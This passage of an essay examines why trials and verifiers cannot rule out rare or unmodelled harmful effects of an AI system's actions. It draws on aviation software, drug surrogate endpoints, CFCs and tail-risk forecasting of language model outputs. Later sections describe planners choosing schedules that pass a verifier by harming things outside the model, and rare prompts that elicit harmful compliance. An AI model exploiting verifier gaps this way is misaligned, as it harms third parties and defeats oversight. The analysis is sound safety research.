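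| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on p | Expected firings in deployment if p equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

To conclude that the channel will act no more than once on average during deployment, the engineers need three trials for every deployed action. If it would be a disaster for the channel to act even once, and they want the probability of that below one per cent, they need about 300 trials for every deployed action.

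### Rare effects among ordinary events

The rule of three assumes that the engineers recognise every time the channel acts. Suppose the new schedule makes the farm's pump cut out on one extra day in 10,000. If the pump never cut out for any other reason, 30,000 days under the new schedule would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure, and about 16,000 days would give an 80 per cent chance. A single failure would reveal the channel.

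But suppose the pump also cuts out on 1 per cent of days for ordinary reasons. A single failure then proves nothing, and the engineers have to compare how often failures occur under each schedule. Let q be the old rate, 0.01, and r the new one, 0.0101. The number of days they need under each schedule is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [q(1 − q) + r(1 − r)] / (r − q)²,

where 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from a power of 80 per cent. This is about 15.6 million days, or nearly 43,000 years, per schedule. Rarer effects are worse still. Without ordinary failures, a channel one hundredth as frequent takes 100 times as many trials to detect, but with them it takes about 10,000 times as many.

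A more specific measurement helps a great deal. If the engineers can distinguish failures caused by low water from those due to power cuts and worn parts, and low water normally causes only one failure in a thousand, the same formula gives roughly 100,000 days. But they must know what kind of failure the channel would cause. If nobody has thought of the path, they have no particular reason to separate one kind of pump failure from another.

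### What aviation software showed about testing

A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

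In the same year, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would need to demonstrate reliability of this order. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure. That is over a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

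Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. In a program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it until it reached the required level, after 23 repairs. Finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

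Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an assessor can conclude from perfect performance. If the assessor knew nothing about the failure rate beforehand and the program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A tester who wants even odds of a billion further hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours, or have strong grounds for confidence before the test. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability* finds that neither a good development process nor a record of success with similar products usually provides such grounds. Industrial practice partly reflects this difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate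 ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their requirement drops to 1.3 years. This exception doesn't help engineers find unmodelled paths from the pump scheduler's actions, although the scheduler seems to qualify because it produces one schedule a day. Engineers can speed up the tests only by simulating the wells, mains and aquifer, and the simulation contains only the causal paths that somebody programmed into it. Simulated tests can reveal mistakes in the scheduler, but a trial that could reveal an unmodelled path takes as long as real groundwater takes to move.

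Another response is to avoid needing such reliability from any one component. British nuclear industry guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, set one in 10,000 as the lowest failure probability that anyone may claim for safety-critical software each time it has to act, so plants add separate safety mechanisms. The waterworks could likewise install a gauge in the farm's well that stops the eastern pumps when the level drops.

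If the channel acts on one day in 10,000 and the gauge fails on one day in 10,000, the chance of both on the same day is one in 100 million only if the two events are independent. They may not be, since a drought could lower the water table and also leave the gauge stuck in dry mud. Butler and Finelli show how hard independence is to test. Suppose each of several versions of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two particular versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure. When failures are common enough to study, independence often turns out to be false. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures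 than independence predicted.

### Conditions that must coincide

Random trials are even less likely to reveal a dormant channel that requires many conditions at once. Suppose the channel requires 30 yes-or-no conditions, each of which holds in half of all trials, independently of the others. All 30 hold together in one trial in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. In 10,000 random trials, the engineers have about one chance in 100,000 of seeing the channel act, even if it acts every time all the conditions hold.

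Littlewood and Strigini argue that software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress, which is a reason to take such channels seriously. Engineers can load a bridge beyond its normal traffic and infer that it is safe under lighter loads, but they have no comparable way to overload a program.

However, most known software faults need far fewer than 30 conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two factors were enough to trigger most of the failures, and none required more than six. If this is typical, engineers can replace random testing with a *covering array*, a list of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors appears in at least one test. For 30 yes-or-no factors, eight tests can cover every combination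 of values for any two factors.

Even combinations of six are manageable. There are 593,775 ways to choose six factors from 30, and each choice has 64 combinations of values, which makes about 38 million combinations in total. But every test covers 593,775 of them at once. A random test misses any particular combination with probability 63/64, so after n random tests the expected number of combinations still uncovered is

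38 million × (63/64)^n.

This falls below 0.01 at about 1,400 tests. A dormant channel that depends on six of the 30 conditions would therefore almost certainly act at least once in that many tests, whereas a channel that depends on all 30 would need about a billion.

This method carries over only partly to unmodelled paths. Covering arrays work best when a single occurrence reveals the fault, as a crash does. If the channel only makes an ordinary pump failure somewhat more likely, the waterworks engineers need many trials of each combination. They also have to list the factors and be able to set them. They can't cause a drought the way a programmer can change a browser's options, and a path that the model omits may well depend on conditions that the model also omits.

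The evidence about faults is also selective, because it comes from failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A fault that needed 30 conditions would seldom have produced a report. A channel can also be rare without involving many factors. If it needs only two conditions, and each holds one day in 10,000, they coincide about once in 100 million days. An array would easily cover that pair if the engineers knew the two conditions and could produce them. Finally, accidental faults are a poor guide to deliberate triggers. Random testing misses a program that responds only to a secret 30-bit password, and covering every combination of six bits would probably miss it too.

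### Raising the frequency of rare conditions

When engineers do know which conditions matter, they can make them more common in trials and correct for it afterwards. Suppose a drought and a pump repair coincide on one day in 10,000. The engineers reproduce the combination in half of their trials and give each of those trials a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If they run 100 trials, and the well runs dry in ten of the 50 with the combination and in none of the others, the estimated frequency of dry wells is 10 × 0.0002/100, or two in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would take about 50,000 days to produce one dry well.

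This method is called *importance sampling*. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to measure how often chatbots give harmful answers. Ordinary tests can miss many of these answers. When asked 313 harmful requests once each, using its most likely wording, the model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They then altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, and weighted each answer by how likely it was in the original model relative to the altered one. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

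The weights require two conditions that a language model meets and the world generally does not. Angell and colleagues can compute the probability of any answer under both the original model and the altered one. The altered model must also be able to give every answer that the original can, since a harmful answer it never gave would be missing from the estimate no matter how many samples they took. Likewise, if the waterworks' engineers reproduce droughts but the channel acts only in a flood, more trials will not reveal it.

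### Extrapolating from near misses

Some methods try to forecast failures that have not yet occurred by measuring how close the system came to them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only safe answers may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and Jones and colleagues can often compute this number directly from the model. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability among the many queries that users will send.

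They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores in a small test set, plot them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it to larger numbers of queries. A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The value of −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so the line predicts about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 to produce the behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time.

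To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

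The method works only if the line stays straight out to the scale of deployment. Jones and colleagues support this with extreme value theory, in which the largest values in samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel pattern, gives a straight line. But a developer cannot learn from the theory which pattern applies or how many queries it takes to appear. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, a longer extrapolation than any they tested.

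Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, distinguish two ways the forecast can fail. The tail of the scores may curve, and if high scores become more common than the line predicts, the forecast is too low. Or deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the test set lacked. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. In an experiment with real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

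Checking that the observed tail has the right shape offers limited protection. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared one model's toxicity scores with and without noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, which left only 100 extreme scores for estimating the shape, the noise appeared to make the tail much heavier, and the fitted curves passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the apparent effect shrank to a thirtieth of its size.

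Schwarzer and Niekum try to make the forecast accurate by changing the model, using the forecast's error as a training signal. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error on new tasks by factors of 14 and about 60. They argue that improving the forecaster instead cannot help when scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. Their remedy requires a system that can be retrained, such as a language model, so the operator of a waterworks could not apply it to an aquifer.

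For an unmodelled path, extrapolation also requires a score that rises as the path comes closer to causing harm. If the engineers already suspect that the path runs through the groundwater, they could base the score on the depth of water in the farm's well, and might notice a steady decline long before the well runs dry. But suppose the eastern wells start to draw on the farm's water only when the pressure underground is low enough to open a crack in a layer of clay. Until the crack opens, the water in the farm's well stays at the same level under both schedules, so a line fitted to the readings predicts no decline.

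## Effects that the test does not record

A test can reveal an unmodelled path only if someone measures something the path changes, and keeps measuring until the change appears. Suppose the waterworks' engineers run a randomised trial for a year and record the level of the farm's well. If the new schedule harms only a wetland further east, or affects the well only in the third year, their records have the same distribution as if no path existed, so no test of them can tell the two cases apart. More trials would eventually reveal a path that rarely has an effect, but they don't help here if each one records only the well's level during the first year.

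This problem is best documented in medicine, because doctors have often made an inference like the operator's and later checked it by counting deaths in large randomised trials. Researchers can run smaller and shorter trials by using a *surrogate endpoint*, which is a laboratory measurement or physical sign, such as blood pressure, used in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival.

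### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice defined a valid surrogate as one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, gives his main condition as an equation. Let Z be the treatment, S(t) the surrogate's history up to time t, and λ the rate at which patients who are still alive die at time t. The condition is

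λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t)).

Prentice's condition is that, among patients with the same surrogate history, those on the treatment die at the same rate as those without it. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* says more simply that the outcome is conditionally independent of the treatment given the surrogate. With A for the treatment, M for the surrogate and W for the true outcome, this is screening off, the property behind the bound TV(W) ≤ TV(M). A treatment that leaves the surrogate's distribution unchanged has TV(M) = 0, so it leaves the outcome's distribution unchanged too. Prentice also wanted the converse, that a treatment which changes the surrogate changes the outcome, but the waterworks operator does not need that.

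The condition is hard to establish. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* compared five-year survival between treatments, separately for patients whose cancer had returned early and those whose cancer had not. It found no significant difference in either group and reported that Prentice's condition was satisfied. But a trial too small to detect a remaining treatment effect would usually have given the same result. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for researchers, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

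### Drugs that suppressed arrhythmias

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. According to Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), these arrhythmias are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the arrhythmias well. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took these drugs, although no trial had tested whether they reduced deaths.

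In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), researchers checked that the surrogate responded to the drugs before comparing them with placebo. They first gave the drugs to patients who had survived a heart attack, then randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to placebo. NEJM Journal Watch reported that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo. Arrhythmias, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

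The researchers could not say how the drugs had killed people. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely path from the drug to death. Flecainide slows electrical signals through the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, signals already travel unevenly, and further slowing can send a signal round in a loop that keeps re-exciting the heart. This path does not run through the extra beats that doctors were counting.

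Two findings support the explanation. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients with non-Q-wave infarctions, heart attacks that tend to leave muscle alive but poorly supplied with blood, and by 1.7 in patients with the other type. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that flecainide set off dangerous rhythms at a concentration about 20 times lower in dogs whose hearts' blood supply was interrupted than in dogs with healed infarctions. The path therefore seems to have had little effect until the heart ran short of blood.

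### A drug that improved cholesterol

People with less heart disease tend to have higher HDL cholesterol and lower LDL cholesterol. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL and lowers LDL. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial, which randomised 15,067 patients to torcetrapib plus a statin or to the statin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72.1 per cent and their LDL had fallen by 24.9 per cent. But they had major cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the rate of the statin-only group and died at 1.58 times its rate.

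The trial was meant to last about four and a half years, but it ended in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* (Williams, Murthy and colleagues, 2018) reports the increases as 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 points for deaths. With about 7,500 patients in each group, that is roughly 90 more events and 30 more deaths.

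Researchers still disagree about the path by which torcetrapib caused the extra deaths. The drug also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, which makes the body retain salt. *Beyond Body Weight* (2026) attributes the deaths to such side effects, which don't depend on cholesterol. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. *High-Density Lipoprotein* adds that side effects would have to be implausibly large to both cancel the whole expected benefit and cause the extra deaths. Barter and colleagues could not rule out harm from the drug's intended action on cholesterol.

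Given this uncertainty, the trial's combination of better cholesterol and more deaths does not by itself refute screening off or the no-path premise. The drug changed the surrogate greatly, so TV(M) was large and the bound allowed a large change in deaths in either direction. If altering cholesterol in this way is itself harmful, the harm ran through a modelled variable and doctors were wrong about that variable's effect.

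Fleming and DeMets describe a trial that comes closer to the operator's inference, because the surrogate hardly changed. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have white blood cells that engulf bacteria but fail to kill them. Researchers thought that the drug interferon-gamma would help the cells kill bacteria. They first planned a short trial to measure only that, but before starting they redesigned it to track infections as well. The drug reduced serious infections by 70 per cent but had no detectable effect on how well the cells killed bacteria. Anyone relying on the surrogate would have concluded that the drug did nothing. The effect they would have missed was beneficial, but they could have missed a harmful one in the same way.

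### How often surrogates mislead

Fleming and DeMets distinguish several ways in which a surrogate can fail. For example, it may be only a symptom of the disease, or the disease may harm patients by several routes and the treatment may block only one. They think surrogates usually fail because the treatment has unintended effects that are unrelated to the disease and so follow an unmodelled path. But they admit that the reasons for particular failures are speculative, even in retrospect.

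Fleming and DeMets take their examples from many fields. In a trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride increased the density of the spine by 35 per cent, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser and also more brittle. We can't calculate a failure rate from these examples, because Fleming and DeMets chose them to support their argument that surrogates mislead.

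Their more systematic evidence comes from 16 major HIV trials that used the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, as a surrogate. The treatment significantly improved the CD4 count in seven of the eight trials where it delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it did not. An improved CD4 count was therefore almost no evidence that the treatment delayed AIDS or death.

Some surrogates have correctly predicted a treatment's benefits. In people with mild high blood pressure, a treatment programme that began with diuretics reduced total mortality by 17 per cent, and a later trial of low-dose diuretics in older people confirmed the benefits for survival, heart attacks and strokes. Fleming and DeMets accept blood pressure as an apparently reliable surrogate for these diuretics, though not for new drugs, which may affect the heart by other routes. Cholesterol misled doctors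 about torcetrapib but correctly predicted the benefit of simvastatin, which lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and total mortality by 30 per cent in a trial of Scandinavian heart patients. A surrogate can thus be valid for one treatment and not for another, and in all these cases researchers found out which it was by counting deaths.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Nobody measured the harmful effect of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for decades. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed these gases in 1928 to replace refrigerants such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which poisoned people when refrigerators leaked. In their tests, the new gas did not burn or harm the animals that breathed it. In 1930, Midgley demonstrated this to the American Chemical Society by inhaling some of the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

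The tests correctly answered the questions that Midgley's team asked. But the stability that makes CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them survive in the lower atmosphere for decades and drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. Scientists already knew about the ozone layer in 1930, when Sydney Chapman published a theory of how sunlight creates and destroys ozone, but the reactions in his theory involved only oxygen.

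James Lovelock detected CFCs in the open air only in the early 1970s. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs release chlorine that destroys ozone, and estimated that the gases last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen by about a third. They could detect the fall because the British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone there since the 1950s, for reasons unrelated to CFCs. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as suspect. Even Molina and Rowland had not foreseen the Antarctic ozone hole, which depends on reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles.

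An ordinary randomised trial would not have found this path, however long it ran, because it can detect only effects that differ between the treated cases and the controls. Suppose researchers had randomly picked half of a country's towns, given CFC refrigerators only to those towns, and compared skin cancer rates for 50 years. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so both groups of towns would have lost the same amount of ozone, and the comparison would have shown no difference.

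The same problem can arise over time. If the waterworks' engineers toss a coin each morning to choose the schedule, but the water table responds over months, the level of the farm's well on any day reflects about a hundred earlier tosses. The level will then differ little between days with the new schedule and days with the old one, even while the new schedule is draining the aquifer. Running each schedule for a year at a time would make the effect visible, but ten years of trials would give only ten observations.

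### An evolved circuit that picked up radio signals

An optimiser can use a channel that its designers never considered. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors into circuits to produce a steady oscillation at 25 kilohertz. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the better ones. This one built each circuit in real hardware and gave it points for a strong output, even if this was only noise, and more points for a steady frequency close to the target. Each measurement lasted two milliseconds.

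Half of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were faint and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to get a good score. The printed tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

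Here the influence ran from the surroundings into the circuit, the opposite direction to an unmodelled path from an action into the world. But the score missed this influence for a similar reason, because the score covered only two milliseconds and a few features of the output. Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of evolution can use any physical property that influences a circuit's behaviour. They also argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because programmers decide in advance how the surroundings can affect a simulated circuit.

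Other circuits depended on laboratory equipment. Some worked only with an oscilloscope attached, because it connected them to electrical ground. Others stopped oscillating when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Repeating the measurements with the equipment still connected would not have exposed these dependencies.

### Recording more outcomes

One remedy is to record many outcomes, including some that nobody expects to change. Williams and colleagues tried this with stored blood from 472 ILLUMINATE patients, measuring 986 proteins before treatment and after three months. In the torcetrapib group, 200 of the proteins changed. A risk score that used nine proteins rose by 1.08 percentage points relative to the statin group, close to the actual increase in cardiovascular events. The Framingham score, a standard formula that includes cholesterol and blood pressure, wrongly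 predicted that torcetrapib would lower the risk by 1.5 points.

This is encouraging, but Williams and colleagues did this work years after the drug was known to be harmful, and the company that makes the protein test funded the analysis. The close match with the actual increase may also be partly luck, because about half of the sampled patients later had a cardiovascular event or died, a far larger share than in the trial as a whole.

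The number of patients a trial needs grows slowly with the number of outcomes it tests. If a trial tested 986 proteins at the 5 per cent level, about 49 would seem to change even if the drug did nothing. Researchers can prevent most of these false alarms by requiring a p-value below 0.05/986 for each protein. To keep 80 per cent power against an effect of a given size, they then need about three times as many patients as they would to test one protein at the 5 per cent level. For a million outcomes, they would need about five times as many.

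Telling which changes matter and measuring in the right place are harder. Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, used genetic evidence to estimate which of the changed proteins cause disease. The evidence on four proteins correctly pointed to higher blood pressure. The evidence on two others pointed to more diabetes, although patients on torcetrapib had better control of their blood sugar. Brody and colleagues also note that a blood test may miss harm that occurs only in other tissue. Similarly, the waterworks' engineers could install a thousand sensors along the river and still miss damage to the aquifer.

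### Outcomes that should not change

Epidemiologists check studies for bias using *negative control outcomes*, which are outcomes that the treatment should not be able to affect. In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues used one to study flu vaccination among older Americans. During the flu season, vaccinated people died at 0.56 times the rate of unvaccinated people. Before the season, when the vaccine could hardly have prevented any flu deaths, the ratio was even lower, at 0.39. Evidently, healthier people had been more likely to get vaccinated, which made the vaccine seem more effective than it was.

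Engineers can use the same check to look for unmodelled paths. If a coin toss chooses the action, and the action is associated with an outcome that it can't affect according to the model, that is evidence of an unmodelled path. Deaths from infection and cancer could have been used this way in ILLUMINATE, since a change in cholesterol should have little effect on them. Williams and colleagues note that these deaths also increased in the torcetrapib group.

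However, an unchanged negative control is only weak evidence that other outcomes are unchanged. In CAST, three patients on the drugs and five on placebo died of causes unrelated to the heart, so these deaths did not reveal the arrhythmias. Negative controls are also harder to interpret without randomisation. One can attribute the difference in deaths before the flu season to healthier people choosing vaccination only by assuming that the vaccine did not prevent deaths at that time other than by preventing flu.

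### Longer follow-up and total mortality

Following cases for longer can reveal delayed effects. *Beyond Body Weight* cites rofecoxib, a painkiller that looked safe in short studies but increased heart attacks and other clotting problems in long-term trials. But a trial cannot reveal an effect that begins after the trial ends, and an operator who has to decide next year cannot wait 50 years for the result. Monitoring can continue after deployment, but by the time it detects a slow effect, much of the harm may be impossible to prevent. CFCs, for example, kept destroying ozone long after governments restricted their production.

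Total mortality is useful because it counts deaths from every cause, including causes nobody thought to list. But DeMets, Psaty and Fleming point out in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that many factors affect outcomes such as survival, which dilutes the effect of any one treatment. Suppose a drug raises deaths from liver failure from one to two per 1,000 patients, and so raises total deaths from 20 to 21 per 1,000. Researchers would need about 13 times as many patients to detect the increase in total deaths as in deaths from liver failure. Total mortality also leaves out nonfatal harm and harm to people outside the trial.

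Effects can also cancel within a total. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 randomised trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent. Total mortality rose by only 1 per cent, which implies that about 70 per cent of the deaths were coronary. Researchers who recorded only the total would have seen almost no effect.

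## Actions that were never tried before deployment

Even a trial that recorded every outcome for fifty years would cover only the actions taken during it. The *support* of a set of tests is the actions and circumstances they covered. Suppose the waterworks' engineers have tried pumping from the eastern wells at every rate up to 40 litres a second, in wet weather and dry, and the AI system now proposes 60. That rate is outside the support, and so is a familiar rate during a kind of drought that never occurred in the trials.

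### Two worlds that agree on every test

Suppose the ground under the farm is one of two kinds. In the first, a layer of clay keeps the farm's water apart from the eastern wells at any pumping rate. In the second, the clay cracks as soon as pumping exceeds 50 litres a second, and the farm's well runs dry. Trials at 40 litres a second or less have the same results in both cases, so no number of them changes a Bayesian's odds between the two. If a channel were merely rare within the tested range, a long clean record would at least rule out the higher frequencies, but it can't rule out a channel that opens only above that range.

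*Towards Safe World Models* describes the same gap in the data that AI systems use to learn to predict their surroundings. A dataset may contain many observations of a scene but few outcomes of a particular action in it, so the dataset's size and visual variety don't show whether it covers that action.

Suppose the well never runs dry at the old rate. Then the term d in the bound TV(W) ≤ TV(M) + d, evaluated for the new rate, is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

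To extend the bound to untested actions, the engineers need an assumption that connects them to tested ones. A common choice is smoothness. Let D(a, b) be the distance between two actions, here the difference between their pumping rates. The assumption is that, with M fixed, replacing a with b shifts the law of W by at most L × D(a, b) in total variation, for some constant L. If tests have shown that d is at most 0.01 for the tested action a, then for the new action b

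d ≤ 0.01 + L × D(a, b).

If L is 0.001 per litre a second, going from 40 to 60 litres a second adds 0.02 to the bound on d, so d is at most 0.03. This bound would be useful if the engineers knew L.

They can't learn L from the tested region alone. The steepest change they find between tested rates shows that L is at least that large, but the effect could change faster elsewhere. If the clay gives way gradually between 50 and 51 litres a second, L is at least 1, a thousand times the assumed value, even though every trial up to 40 shows no change. Trials can therefore refute the claim that L is at most 0.001, but they can't verify it.

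Physical laws can sometimes be used to predict the effects of actions that were never tried. When clay confines an aquifer, the water level falls roughly in proportion to the pumping rate, so a few measurements at low rates are enough to predict the level at higher ones. But this rule assumes that the clay stays intact, which it does in only one of the two worlds.

Even knowing L is of limited use when an action has many parts. Suppose a schedule sets a pumping rate for each of 24 hours, on a scale from 0 to 1. The engineers would need 10²⁴ tests to ensure that every possible schedule is within 0.05 of a tested one in every hour. Other actions have no natural measure of distance. For a system that writes computer programs, distance could be the number of characters that differ between two programs, but L would then have to be enormous, because changing one character can reverse what a program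 does.

### Why planners choose actions that the model gets wrong

An untested action picked at random might well be harmless. But a planner compares many actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. A prediction can be favourable because the action is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose all the candidate actions are equally good, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 100 candidates will then appear about 2.5 units better than it is, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the candidates are unfamiliar actions outside the support, where the errors have a standard deviation of 10. Among 10,000 candidates, the highest error is about 3.8 for the familiar actions and about 25 for the 100 unfamiliar ones, so the planner will almost certainly choose an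 unfamiliar action.

The model in this example is right on average. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a model can be well calibrated on average, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and still be poorly calibrated on the plans a planner selects. The survey also distinguishes this problem from ordinary change in the environment, because here the optimiser causes the shift away from the data.

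*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

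*Back on Track* (2026) applies a milder restriction to a planner that steps in when a controller goes off course. The planner has to consider varied actions to find a correction, but implausible ones take its model away from the training data, where the search can exploit the model's errors. The planner therefore samples actions close to what the controller would have done, in directions that the collected data support. According to the paper, this reduces the exploitation of model errors but does not eliminate it.

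Stronger search doesn't always make matters worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the scores planners predicted for their plans with the scores they received. All the planners overestimated their scores, by 2.05 to 2.19 points when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 points at 30 steps. Some optimism was expected because of how the researchers had fitted the model's estimates of long-run value. The proposed planner, which combines gradient-based optimisation with random sampling, showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did. The toy calculation therefore gives the direction of the danger but not its size, which depends on how many large errors the search can reach.

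These studies concern errors about quantities that the model does predict, but an unmodelled path gives the planner a further reason to go wrong. Suppose the AI system has to cut the electricity bill while keeping the pressure, chlorine and reservoir level within limits. The verifier rejects any schedule that saves money by letting the pressure drop, but accepts one that saves money by drawing down the farm's water, because the model doesn't include that effect. The cheapest schedules that pass may therefore tend to be those that save money by harming something outside the model. This can happen without any hostile purpose in the system, and a better optimiser will find more such schedules.

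Restricting an AI to certified actions limits the problem only if the verifier can recognise when an action or its conditions fall outside the data. For example, if a pumping rate was safe in a wet year, a model that omits groundwater will not flag the same rate as untested in a dry year.

### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear device that used a new kind of fuel, at Bikini Atoll. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the device produced 15.

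On the usual explanation, this is a clear example of an unmodelled path. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on the legal dispute over the risks of a particle collider, reports that the designers' model left out the reactions of one form, lithium-7. Those reactions supposedly contributed to the explosion.

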